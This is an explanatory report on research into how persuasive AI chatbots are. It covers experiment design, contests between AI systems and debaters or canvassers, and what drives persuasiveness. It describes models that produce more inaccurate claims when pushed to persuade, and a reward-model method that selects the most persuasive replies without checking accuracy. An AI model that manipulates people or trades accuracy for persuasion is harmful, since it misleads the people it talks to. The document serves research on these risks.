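# Can AI systems reliably persuade many people of many things, including falsehoods?

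## What does "reliably persuasive" mean, and how is it measured?

AI persuasion occurs when communication from an artificial intelligence system changes what people believe, prefer or do. These systems are mostly large language models, which developers train on very large amounts of text and which can write and hold a conversation, as in chatbots such as ChatGPT. How persuasive they might become was a prominent question from October 2023, when Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, wrote on social media that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. He thought this might lead to "some very strange outcomes", as Lee (2023) reported in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*.

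The post did not define superhuman persuasion, and people have since used the term in at least three ways. Two months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a plan for tracking dangerous capabilities, ranked persuasion on four levels. A model at the lowest level is about as persuasive as a low-quality article. At the medium level it matches an ordinary opinion piece or a conversation with a randomly chosen person, and at the high level it matches "a country-wide change agent". At the critical level, the only one OpenAI described as superhuman, a model could convince "almost anyone" to act on a belief that goes against their own interest.

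A year later the company used a much lower bar. For OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), the safety report on its o1 model, human readers graded replies to posts from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. "Clear superhuman performance" meant a better than 95% chance that a model's reply would outscore a randomly chosen human reply. OpenAI's models reached roughly 80–90%. The readers judged how persuasive the text seemed, and nobody measured whether it changed their minds. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) uses "superhuman" differently, for a system meaningfully better in several important respects than the best human persuaders. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the four levels of 2023 and moved persuasion outside the risks that the framework tracks.

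### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasive language models, Jones and Bergen (2024) treat influence as the broadest category, which includes coercion. Persuasion is influence that works through a person's thinking and that the person could in principle resist. It is rational when it relies openly on evidence and argument. Manipulation is persuasion that covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide, and deception is manipulation that works by producing a false belief. Under these definitions, much persuasion is neither manipulative nor deceptive.

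People confuse the three partly because writers use the words differently. Some reserve "persuasion" for honest argument. Most experimenters use it more broadly, since a person or a model instructed to change someone's mind will usually mix methods. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a fitness coach who, in the same session, persuades rationally by citing the proven health benefits of exercise and manipulates by shaming the client's body. Selective use of facts is even harder to classify, because the listener can come away with a lopsided picture even when every statement is true. Jones and Bergen see no clear boundary in such cases.

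Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts existing accounts roughly into those that treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Manipulation is not always hidden, contrary to a popular view, since people notice nagging and guilt trips. It also doesn't require a falsehood. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that someone can play on another person's emotions without giving them any false belief.

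Ordinary definitions of lying depend on what the speaker believes and intends, which makes them hard to apply to language models, because researchers disagree about whether models have beliefs or intentions. Jones and Bergen therefore define deception by behaviour. They count any output that induces a false belief as deception in a broad sense, and reserve "strategic deception" for cases where the tendency to mislead changes with instructions or rewards. A chatbot that invents a statistic by accident deceives only in the broad sense. Burtell and Woodside warned in *Artificial Influence* (2023) that a system may also persuade without anyone planning it. By October 2025, accidental AI persuasion worried Sam Altman more than intentional takeover, according to the summary of his Conversations with Tyler interview, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025).

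The honesty of a method is also separate from the truth of the conclusion, since a speaker can invent figures to support a true claim or give sound evidence for one that later turns out to be false. Most experiments record only that a belief changed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, measured both how often a model used manipulative tactics and, separately, how far people's beliefs and choices changed. More frequent use of the tactics did not consistently go with greater success in changing them. The researchers called their measure of change "persuasive efficacy" because fair arguments may have contributed to it as well as unfair ones. A change in ratings is therefore evidence of persuasion in the broad sense, but to show manipulation,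 researchers have to examine what the model wrote.

### Four claims

Someone who describes an AI as reliably persuasive could mean any of the following, in rising order of strength:

- On most topics, a conversation with the AI changes people's views in the intended direction on average.
- The AI changes people's views more than human persuaders do.
- The AI moves nearly every person at least somewhat on nearly every topic.
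- The AI can bring any given person to accept any given claim.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people. Studies like this one provide evidence that the average persuasive effect is positive, but that average does not show how well a skilled human would have persuaded the same people, however large the sample.

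An AI can out-persuade humans while having only a small effect, since shifting opinion by two points beats shifting it by one. The comparison also depends on which humans take part and what the researchers let them do. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), all the chatbots out-persuaded a human advocate on immigration, but the advocate appeared in a video of 30 to 60 seconds, while the median chatbot wrote 614 words in a live exchange and could answer objections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test, with live text conversations on both sides and championship debaters among the humans. The AI systems were more persuasive on all ten policy issues. Among people who began opposed to the stance being argued, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, well above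 the share that the human persuaders won over. Some of the rest may have moved without changing sides, so the figure does not show whether nearly everyone moved somewhat. It does show that one conversation with a leading model could not be counted on to win over a particular opponent.

The answer also depends on what counts as persuasion. Linch accepts that AI systems beat experts in these experiments, but also counts relationship-building, mass persuasion and inventing new ideologies as persuasion. By that broader definition, Linch guesses that current systems rank somewhere between a median human and a median professional.

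The largest gap is between moving nearly everyone somewhat and convincing anyone of anything. If a chatbot raises a person's belief that the Earth is flat from 2 out of 100 to 7, the person has moved but still thinks the Earth is round. Further conversations might add more or nothing, and we can't tell which from one result. Convincing anyone of anything also means convincing people of claims they have the strongest reasons to reject, such as those they can check for themselves or would lose money by accepting. A sample of policy questions on which ordinary people already disagree contains few such claims.

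The order reflects ambition more than strict logic. For example, an AI could have remarkable breadth, moving nearly everyone by one point on nearly every topic, and still be less persuasive than skilled humans who moved the same people by two points.

### The standard experiment

Most of the evidence comes from one kind of experiment, and Hackenburg and colleagues ran a typical version in the attitude studies of their 2026 paper. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant first answered three questions, on a scale from 0 to 100, about how much they agreed with a British policy stance, and the researchers averaged the answers. Software then randomly assigned each participant to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control conversation. Each conversation had between 2 and 10 pairs of messages, typically six over about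 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. Afterwards, participants answered the same three questions.

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and every other trait, including those nobody measured. If their later ratings differ by more than chance would produce, the conversation is the likely cause. People's ratings also drift when nobody argues with them, because they think again or place the slider a little differently. The control group, which in this study chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, measures that drift. If the persuaded group rises from 50 to 62 while the control group rises from 50 to 52, the persuasive effect is 10 points and the other two are drift. Researchers usually also adjust for the first rating, which accounts for much of the difference between people and so makes the estimate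 more precise.

Studies use different control groups, which affects the size of the effects they measure. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, the control group watched an unrelated video or looked at a blank page. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group information cards that favoured one side. An effect measured against slanted cards is what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, so it tends to look smaller than if the same conversation were measured against a blank page. This difference alone would make a ranking of studies by their headline figures misleading.

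Dropouts can also make randomised groups less comparable. In each of the four experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 3.5% and 5% of participants had a partner but never gave a final answer, and in two experiments the dropout rate differed between groups. When the researchers recalculated the results under unfavourable assumptions about the missing people, the AI's advantage over humans remained.

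A last safeguard is preregistration, which means that before collecting data, researchers file a public, dated record of what they will measure and how they will analyse it. Without this record, a team could try several outcomes and analyses and report whichever looked best, and readers couldn't tell. Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered all four experiments but not the follow-up survey of participants months later, so its results call for somewhat more caution.

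### Reading the numbers

Points on a 0–100 scale are the easiest unit to follow, but studies use different scales, so many report effects in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how spread out the answers are. When answers follow a bell curve, about two-thirds lie within one standard deviation of the average. Dividing an effect by the standard deviation lets readers compare results across scales.

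*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) includes a conventional experiment with 1,406 people, in which a chatbot openly argued against each person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everybody. The effect was 0.36 standard deviations, which is about 11 points if answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, and about 7 if they have one of 20. On a bell curve, a shift of this size would move someone from the middle of public opinion to a position beyond about 64% of the public. One drawback of this unit is that the same movement in points counts for more on a topic where people already think alike, because the spread is smaller.

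The 95% confidence interval for this estimate was 0.305 to 0.412. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true average effect. The interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate; the standard error, here 0.027, measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample. The whole interval is well above zero, so chance is a poor explanation for the result.

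Such an interval describes only the uncertainty about the average, though readers easily mistake it for the range of individual responses. With four times as many participants it would be half as wide, even if most of them had never changed their minds. A study can therefore estimate a persuader's average effect very reliably even when the persuader's success with any one person is largely unpredictable.

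### Equal averages, different powers

Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, all starting at 50 on the scale. In one group, everyone moves up by 10 points. In the other, 20 people move up by 50 points and 80 do not move. The average change is 10 points in both groups, because the changes in each add up to 1,000 points.

| After the conversation | Everyone moves 10 | 20 people move 50 |
|---|---|---|
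| Average rating | 60 | 60 |
| Rating of the middle person | 60 | 50 |
| Standard deviation of ratings | 0 | 20 |
| People who moved at all | 100 | 20 |
| People at 75 or above | 0 | 20 |

A campaign in a close referendum might prefer the persuader who moves all 100 undecided people by 10 points, because they would all then lean its way. A swindler or a recruiter for an extreme cause would rather have the one who moves 20 people by 50 points and the rest not at all, since they need a few complete converts and a mild lean is no use to them. The even shift supports the claim that an AI moves nearly every person, and the uneven one contradicts it. Neither comes close to showing that the persuader could win over any person it chose, because the first leaves nobody holding the view firmly and the second leaves 80 of the 100 people where they started.

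An average can also hide movement in the wrong direction. If 60 people rise by 20 points, 20 fall by 10 and 20 don't change, the mean change is again 10 points, even though a fifth of the audience moved away from the persuader's position.

Real data are harder to interpret than this, because experimenters can't observe how a participant would have answered without the conversation. Someone who goes from 50 to 60 might have done so anyway. Experimenters can estimate the average effect well and still know little about how it varies between individuals. They can compare the distribution of final ratings with that of the control group, or calculate effects separately by age or political leaning. These checks help, but a subgroup's result is also an average and may come from a few people whose ratings changed a lot.

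### What the standard design leaves out

Participants in these studies have all agreed to take part. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the studies therefore test persuasion under unusually easy conditions, because people volunteer their attention to long, dense conversations that they would avoid elsewhere. Hackenburg and colleagues list the same limitation. If a conversation moves people by 10 points but only one person in fifty would ever have it, the average change across the population is 0.2 points. Tadepalli adds that willing participants probably do not hold their beliefs very strongly. That is less certain, since participants on Prolific also come for the money. Velez and colleagues found modest effects when a chatbot inserted its arguments during everyday use, and they suggest that one possible reason is that persuasive conversations were rare.

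Participants usually give the second rating within minutes of the last message. Over the next month they may forget the arguments, hear the other side or talk the matter over with friends, and only a later survey can show whether their opinion has changed again. Such surveys cost more, and some participants never reply.

A change in belief may not change what people do. Someone may agree more strongly that a charity deserves support and still give it nothing. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measured participants' beliefs, then gave them tasks in which they could commit themselves, first in principle and then with money. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), asked participants to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses.

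Some participants may also report a change of mind because they think the researchers want one, since they can usually tell which way the conversation was pushing. People in the control group receive no such hint, so random assignment does not remove the problem. It affects comparisons between AI and human persuaders less, because both argue for the same stance and a wish to please would raise both results. Hackenburg and colleagues still found an effect of AI conversations five to ten months later, and politeness is a poor explanation for an effect that lasts that long. However, most of the effect had faded by then, and politeness could still explain the part that faded. Researchers can also ask participants to do something more demanding, such as signing their own name. A signature is harder to attribute to politeness than a higher number on a scale, though the request to sign still comes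 from the people running the study.

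## How much does one conversation with an AI change minds, compared with skilled people?

Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had AI systems and several groups of people argue for the same political positions in live text chats. One conversation with an AI moved participants' views by about 13 points on a 0–100 scale, and one with a championship debater moved them by about 8. Earlier studies had found AI and people about equally persuasive on average, but many used much weaker models and tested a single written message.

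### Early comparisons

*Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), an early study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compared arguments written by people and by Claude. The researchers chose 28 topics on which few people have settled views, such as ethical rules for space exploration, and wrote a claim for each side. Three people and several Claude models each wrote an argument of about 250 words for every claim. Readers rated their agreement with a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument and rated it again. The human arguments changed ratings slightly more than those by Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, but chance could explain the difference. Most readers changed their rating by one point or not at all. When an older Claude model argued against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, ratings barely changed.

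Each generation of Claude models was more persuasive than the last, which suggested that the tie would not last. The human writers were not experts, although the most persuasive could win a bonus. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) pointed out that readers of the human arguments were much more likely to have taken part more than once, and that Anthropic averaged results across different claims instead of comparing arguments for the same claim. Either problem could have skewed the result, so the tie is weak evidence of how AI and human writers compared, even in 2024.

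Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) searched for experiments that compared AI and human persuaders directly, and combined the results of the seven they accepted in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*. These experiments had 17,422 participants and made 12 separate comparisons. On average, the AI systems were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09), an advantage so small that it would make no practical difference.

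The individual results varied a lot, however. Hölbling and colleagues estimated that about 76% of the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. The AI did better in some settings and the people did better in others. When the researchers considered the model, topic and format together, AI systems did better relative to people in conversations than in single messages. The researchers warn against relying on this finding, because 12 results are too few to separate the effects of so many factors.

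Their search ended in May 2025 and covered models from GPT-3 (2020) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single message, which probably understated how persuasive the AI could be. In their 2025 study of 19 models, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%. The message moved people by about 7 points and the conversation by about 10. But people also tend to be more persuasive in conversation, so the difference in format doesn't establish whether an AI or a person would persuade more in a live conversation.

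### AI against debaters and canvassers

In the 2026 experiments, AI and human persuaders held live conversations with participants. Each conversation covered one of ten British policy stances and typically lasted about 14 minutes. The AI persuaders were leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all instructed to persuade by providing information.

Hackenburg and colleagues recruited four kinds of human persuader. The first group was 132 laypeople chosen at random from Prolific, and the second was 87 others who had qualified through a four-round online persuasion tournament. The tournament also gave the qualifiers practice, although they learned only whether they had advanced, not how persuasive they had been. The third group was 56 elite debaters from world championship debating. Before the experiment, each held about five practice conversations with real participants, which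 took around an hour and a half. The fourth group was 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and the median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations in their career.

Across the experiments, the experts could also choose their issues, research them in advance and compete for bonuses of £1,000. The canvassers saw the issues a week ahead, competed for the same prizes as the tournament winners and earned £140 an hour, compared with about £12 for the people they were trying to persuade.

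| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

All the effects are relative to the control group. Human skill mattered, since the championship debaters moved people almost twice as far as the random laypeople did. But the AI's lead over the debaters (4.6 points) was larger than the debaters' lead over the laypeople (3.6 points).

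The canvassers did about as well as the tournament winners, and the 0.3-point difference was well within the margin of error. Only 19 canvassers took part, so their result is weaker evidence about their profession than the other results are about their groups. But the 95% confidence interval for the AI's lead over the canvassers ran from 4.3 to 7.5 points, which rules out a tie with these particular canvassers.

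Because the AI could lead on average and still be less persuasive than a few exceptional people, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of each human persuader in the first two experiments, which included coached debaters. None of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI average of about 13.9 points in that analysis. Some people have more than one estimate because they took part in more than one role. Persuaders within each group also seemed to differ little, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points.

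These individual estimates are much less certain than the group averages. The uncoached debaters held about 18 conversations each, so it is hard to distinguish skill from luck. The result makes it unlikely that many of these people were more persuasive than the AI. It can't rule out that someone else is, since the world's best persuaders may never have used Prolific or entered a debating championship.

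### Coaching the debaters

The debaters began with no information about what worked, so in the second experiment Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of them a coaching tool. These debaters could use it to practise against the AI that had beaten them and review their record of past conversations. The tool also showed them what the AI would have written at key moments.

The coached debaters moved participants by 9.7 points, 4.1 points less than the AI in the same experiment. Debaters without coaching had trailed the AI in their own experiment by 6.0 points, so the gap closed by about a third. Comparing the 4.1-point gap with the 4.6 points in the table would understate this change, because the table pools the AI conversations from three experiments.

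Coaching may not explain all of that gain, because the researchers did not randomly assign debaters to coached and uncoached groups within one experiment. The coached group took part later and was smaller, so extra experience or the absence of weaker persuaders could also have contributed. Coaching did not change the debaters' writing much. Their messages grew from an average of 54 words to 59, while the AI's averaged 294 and arrived in under a second. Coached debaters did match an AI that the researchers had limited to human speed and message length.

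### Was the contest fair?

Some rules of the contest made things harder for the human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the persuaders' messages. Persuaders also couldn't type while waiting for a reply, so they had to write every message from scratch once it arrived. A campaign worker who answers voters by text would have prepared paragraphs ready to paste. Prepared text might have helped the debaters close more of the gap, though nobody has tested how much.

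A company or campaign that deploys a chatbot still benefits from its writing speed. That speed would be an unfair advantage only if the question were who argues better word for word. The unrestricted comparison is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to use a chatbot or hire debaters to answer text messages.

The available evidence suggests that participants would not have resisted the AI more had they known it was one. Chen and colleagues had the same chatbot introduce itself to some participants as a human and to others as an AI, and found no difference in its effect on their views. That experiment used an older model and covered only one topic, immigration. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

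A larger gap in the evidence is that all the persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, whereas much persuasion in ordinary life comes from people we trust, such as friends, relatives, doctors and coworkers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that such relationships can make text messages unusually effective. A debater or chatbot with a better argument than your sister may still have less influence on how you vote, but these experiments didn't test that.

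They also included no experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians. Besides arguing for a policy, such people choose whom to approach and when, offer concessions, and follow up over weeks or months. A single conversation with an assigned stranger gives them little chance to use those skills. Canvassers usually work in person, so a text chat kept them from using some of their skills. The results are therefore stronger evidence that AI outperforms skilled people at one particular task than that it outperforms professional persuaders at their own jobs.

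The participants had agreed to take part and were being paid, which helped both the AI and the human persuaders. This probably inflates the absolute figures, both the 13 points and the 8, more than it affects the persuaders' ranking. But experiments may also understate what AI can do. Linch points out that practical and ethical limits make it hard to draw out a model's full persuasive ability in a laboratory, and that academic studies lag behind the newest systems.

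### Speech and face-to-face conversation

A person in the same room has a voice, a face and often a reputation to draw on, which might be expected to help them persuade, but research on political messages and conversations gives only modest support for this. Hackenburg and colleagues cite one study in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text. In another, adding skilled, non-judgmental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive. Neither study compared people with an AI.

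Speech might reduce the AI's lead simply by slowing it down. A 294-word reply takes about two minutes to say aloud, and few listeners would sit through several of those. Coached debaters tied with an AI that wrote at human speed, so a spoken contest could be much closer than the written one. But this is a guess from the text results, and spoken conversation differs from text in many ways besides pace.

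Spoken conversations with an AI change opinions. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had people in the United Kingdom talk aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes on whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The 616 participants included a control group who recorded their own views without a conversation. When the model took the position that feminism had not gone far enough, opinions shifted towards that position by 0.96 points on an 11-point scale (about 10 points on a 0–100 scale). When it took the opposite position, opinions shifted the other way by 0.38 points (about 4 on a 0–100 scale).

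The researchers had told the model to hold a position but not to persuade anyone, so an AI told to persuade might have moved people more. A version with no assigned position also moved people by 0.37 towards "not far enough". The experiment had no human persuaders and no text version, so it cannot show whether a person would have done better or whether speech makes an AI more or less persuasive. According to Frantzi and colleagues, little evidence compares voice-based AI with either humans or text-based AI.

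OpenAI's earlier *GPT-4o system card* (2024), a safety report on the same model, concluded that the model's voice did not meaningfully increase the risks the company was tracking. It rated persuasion overall as borderline medium, roughly the level of an ordinary opinion piece. That judgment is more than two years old and concerns a model since retired, so it is a poor guide to what current voice systems can do.

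### Compared with political advertising

For a campaign deciding how to spend its money, political advertisements are a more useful comparison with AI conversations than champion debaters are, because most voters see advertisements and few ever debate a policy with a champion.

Chen and colleagues compared chatbot conversations with videos in two experiments with 10,417 people, using Claude models from 2024 and early 2025. In one, some participants watched a three-minute video in which a teacher described talented students who could not afford college because of their immigration status. Others discussed cheaper tuition for such students with a chatbot. Support for the policy rose about as much after the video (0.35 points on a five-point scale) as after the chat (0.36). In the other experiment, the videos were ordinary campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on immigration, transgender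 rights and the minimum wage. The chatbot again did no better, and on the full five-point scale it did slightly worse.

Newer models were more persuasive than an advertisement in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, whose three authors had all worked on the earlier study. The advertisement raised the share of people who supported the tuition policy by 13.5 percentage points, while conversations with four chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3 points. The least persuasive chatbot, xAI's Grok 4, raised it by 18.8 points. These figures measure changes in the share of supporters, so they are not comparable with the 13 points that the British participants moved along a 0–100 scale.

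On the minimum wage, the chatbots raised opposition to an increase by 13.6 percentage points, against 5.9 for a video advertisement. This comparison is less reliable because a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* instead took the advertisement's effect from an earlier study by the same researchers and adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants. Without the adjustment, the advertisement's effect was 9.7 points, which would cut the chatbots' lead roughly in half.

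Better models, simpler instructions and more text per conversation could each have contributed to the change between the two studies. The older chatbots followed guidance from training materials for canvassers, which told them to listen, build rapport and acknowledge emotions. The newer ones were instructed either to persuade or to persuade with information. They also wrote a median of 614 words per conversation, compared with 281 in the earlier experiment that used campaign advertisements.

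The chatbots also took up more of people's time. Reading 614 words takes about two and a half minutes at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute, and people also spent time typing replies. The advertisement lasted a minute at most. Per minute of attention, the immigration advertisement therefore won over at least 13.5 percentage points of people, compared with at most about 8 for the chatbots. That matters to a campaign that has to compete for every minute, but it doesn't make the advertisement more persuasive overall, because a second minute of it might have added little.

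Chen and colleagues simulated what it would cost a campaign to find voters, get their attention and change their minds. They estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with conventional methods. These estimates used the older models, which were no more persuasive than advertisements, so the saving did not depend on the chatbot being more persuasive. But they concluded that conventional campaigning was much easier to expand. A campaign with more money can buy more advertising slots, but it has no equally simple way to get millions of people to start talking to its chatbot.

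## What makes AI systems persuasive?

In the contests over policy issues, the AI systems that beat the debaters and canvassers were all instructed to persuade by providing information. Hackenburg and colleagues chose this instruction because it had worked best in their earlier study of 19 models, which *Science* published in December 2025. That study is the main source of evidence on why some AI systems persuade better than others. The methods that raised persuasion most also tended to make the models state more factual claims in a conversation, and a smaller share of those claims were true.

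### Testing several factors at once

Between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with 42,357 British adults. Some people joined more than one experiment, so the total of 76,977 participants counts them more than once. The experiments followed the standard design, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The 707 stances covered subjects from housing to national security and were balanced between left and right.

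The researchers randomly assigned which model each person talked to, which persuasion strategy the model used, and whether it had information about the person. In two of the experiments, they also randomized whether the model had extra help in being persuasive. This let them estimate how much each factor added to the model's persuasiveness.

They then used GPT-4o to extract every checkable claim, 466,769 in all, and a version of the same model with web search to rate the accuracy of each from 0 to 100. Two professional fact-checkers did the same for 198 messages. Their results correlated closely with the automated ones, at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy (a correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly together). All 198 messages came from one version of GPT-4o, so this check is weaker evidence that the automated method works on messages from other models.

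### Training a model to persuade

Developers first train a language model to predict text. In a second stage, called post-training, they shape how it behaves, for example to make it helpful in conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of using post-training to make models more persuasive.

One method was to train models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added 0.3 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

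The other method used a second model, called a reward model, to choose among the chatbot's replies. The researchers trained it on 56,283 conversations in which they knew how much the participant's opinion had changed, so that it could predict that change from a conversation still in progress. During the experiment, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. Suppose someone objects that a new railway would cost too much. One draft might give the cost of similar lines, another might ask about the person's commute, and a third might repeat an earlier argument. If the reward model predicts shifts of 8, 5 and 4 points, the person sees the cost figures even if they are wrong, because the procedure doesn't check accuracy.

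The reward model raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from 5.9 points to 9.0. This 51% increase, which the researchers highlight, was the largest they found. A much larger Llama model gained 28%. Commercial models such as GPT-4.5 gained only 0.6 points on average, from a starting effect of 9.8. The researchers suggest that each of these models writes similar drafts, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

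With the reward model, the small model was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and people can run models of that size on a laptop. The data is probably the hardest part to copy, since few organisations have tens of thousands of conversations with a measured change of opinion for each. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, does not release such transcripts, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models.

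OpenAI's own post-training increased persuasiveness more than the reward model did for any commercial system. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. OpenAI has not disclosed everything it changed, so it is unclear which change was responsible.

### Telling a model how to persuade

The researchers also gave the models one of eight instructions, most based on research into how people persuade each other. The table shows the results from the third experiment, which used only commercial models.

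| Strategy | Instruction to the model | Effect compared with the basic instruction (points) | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Present many facts and pieces of evidence | +2.8 | 21.8 |
| Free choice | Use any or none of the other strategies | +1.9 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Use techniques from parliamentary debates | +1.2 | 12.8 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 4.3 |
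| Storytelling | Share experiences and build a narrative | −0.8 | 6.9 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree | −0.9 | 12.0 |
| Moral reframing | Appeal to the listener's own moral values | −1.8 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the listener's views before arguing | −3.5 | 2.4 |

Across all three experiments, AI systems given the information instruction moved people by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points with the basic instruction. The poor results for storytelling and deep canvassing apply to AI systems using those methods in a short text chat. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people may find an AI less empathic than a person, which would weaken methods that rely on a personal connection.

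Strategies that produced more checkable claims per conversation, a measure called information density, generally persuaded better. The researchers estimated that each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. The correlation between claims and persuasion across the strategies was 0.77, but with only eight strategies the uncertainty was very wide, from 0.09 to 0.99.

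The norms strategy is an exception, because it produced almost three times as many claims as the basic instruction but was slightly less persuasive. The content of the claims probably matters as well as their number, since a statement that most people support a policy is easy to check but gives the listener little reason to think the policy would work.

The reward model's results also suggest that persuasion depends on more than the number of claims. The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models. At 0.3 points per claim, that would account for about 0.35 points of the 2.3-point gain in persuasion. Most of the gain must have come from something else about the replies it selected, such as more relevant claims or clearer arguments. Information density explained an estimated 44% of the differences in persuasion across all the study's conditions, and 75% among the commercial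 models.

### Personalisation

Many people have worried that AI systems could persuade by tailoring messages to each person. The idea became prominent after claims that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used personal data to target voters in 2016. Hackenburg and colleagues cite both research that stresses how powerful AI personalisation could be, including a trial of GPT-4 by Salvi and colleagues, and studies that found little or no benefit.

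Their own study tested three methods of personalisation. In the simplest, the model received the participant's first rating and a written explanation of it. The other two used this information and nine further details, such as age, education, party and trust in AI, in training or in the reward model. On average, personalisation added 0.4 points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 0.6) to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added as much as 1 point. The sample was large enough to measure this small benefit precisely, which smaller studies could not do.

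Tailoring may still matter, because the comparison measures only what advance information adds. A chatbot with no profile can respond to what the participant writes. If someone says that they oppose a tax because their rent has gone up, the chatbot can address rents without being given their age or party. The profiles also contained little compared with what a chatbot could learn from months of private conversations, and the study didn't test how useful that information would be.

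Knowing which group someone belonged to helped only a little, which suggests that people respond to the same arguments in broadly similar ways. If arguments that persuaded one group had put off another, this knowledge would have helped much more.

### More persuasive, less accurate

Overall, the fact-checking model rated 81% of the claims as accurate (above 50 out of 100). The share was lower where persuasion was higher. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o used the information strategy, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. For GPT-4.5, the share similarly fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, and its share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower. The reward model reduced accuracy in the open models by only 2 points. Imitating successful conversations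 improved accuracy by 5 points, but didn't make the models more persuasive.

Although a smaller share of GPT-4o's claims were accurate with the information strategy, listeners heard more accurate claims, as well as many more inaccurate ones, because it made more claims overall. It made more than 25 per conversation, of which, at 62% accuracy, about 15 would be accurate and 10 inaccurate. With the other strategies it made fewer than 10, of which about 2 would be inaccurate.

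Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the combined effect of the most persuasive model, training, instruction and personalisation. They used machine learning to find the 500 conversations with the most promising combinations. Participants in those conversations moved 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 across the study, and those who had disagreed at the start moved an average of 26.1 points. The conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% across the study.

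The evidence suggests that the false claims were a by-product of asking a model for more facts than it can reliably supply, rather than the cause of the extra persuasion. A Llama model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one using the ordinary information strategy. That test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But conditions with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims.

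If falsehoods are a by-product, developers could reduce them without losing much persuasive power. The 2026 experiments give this idea some support. Accuracy varied widely between the models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, and some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders. The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy found in 2025 may therefore come from particular models and training methods rather than from persuasion itself.

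### Slowing the AI down

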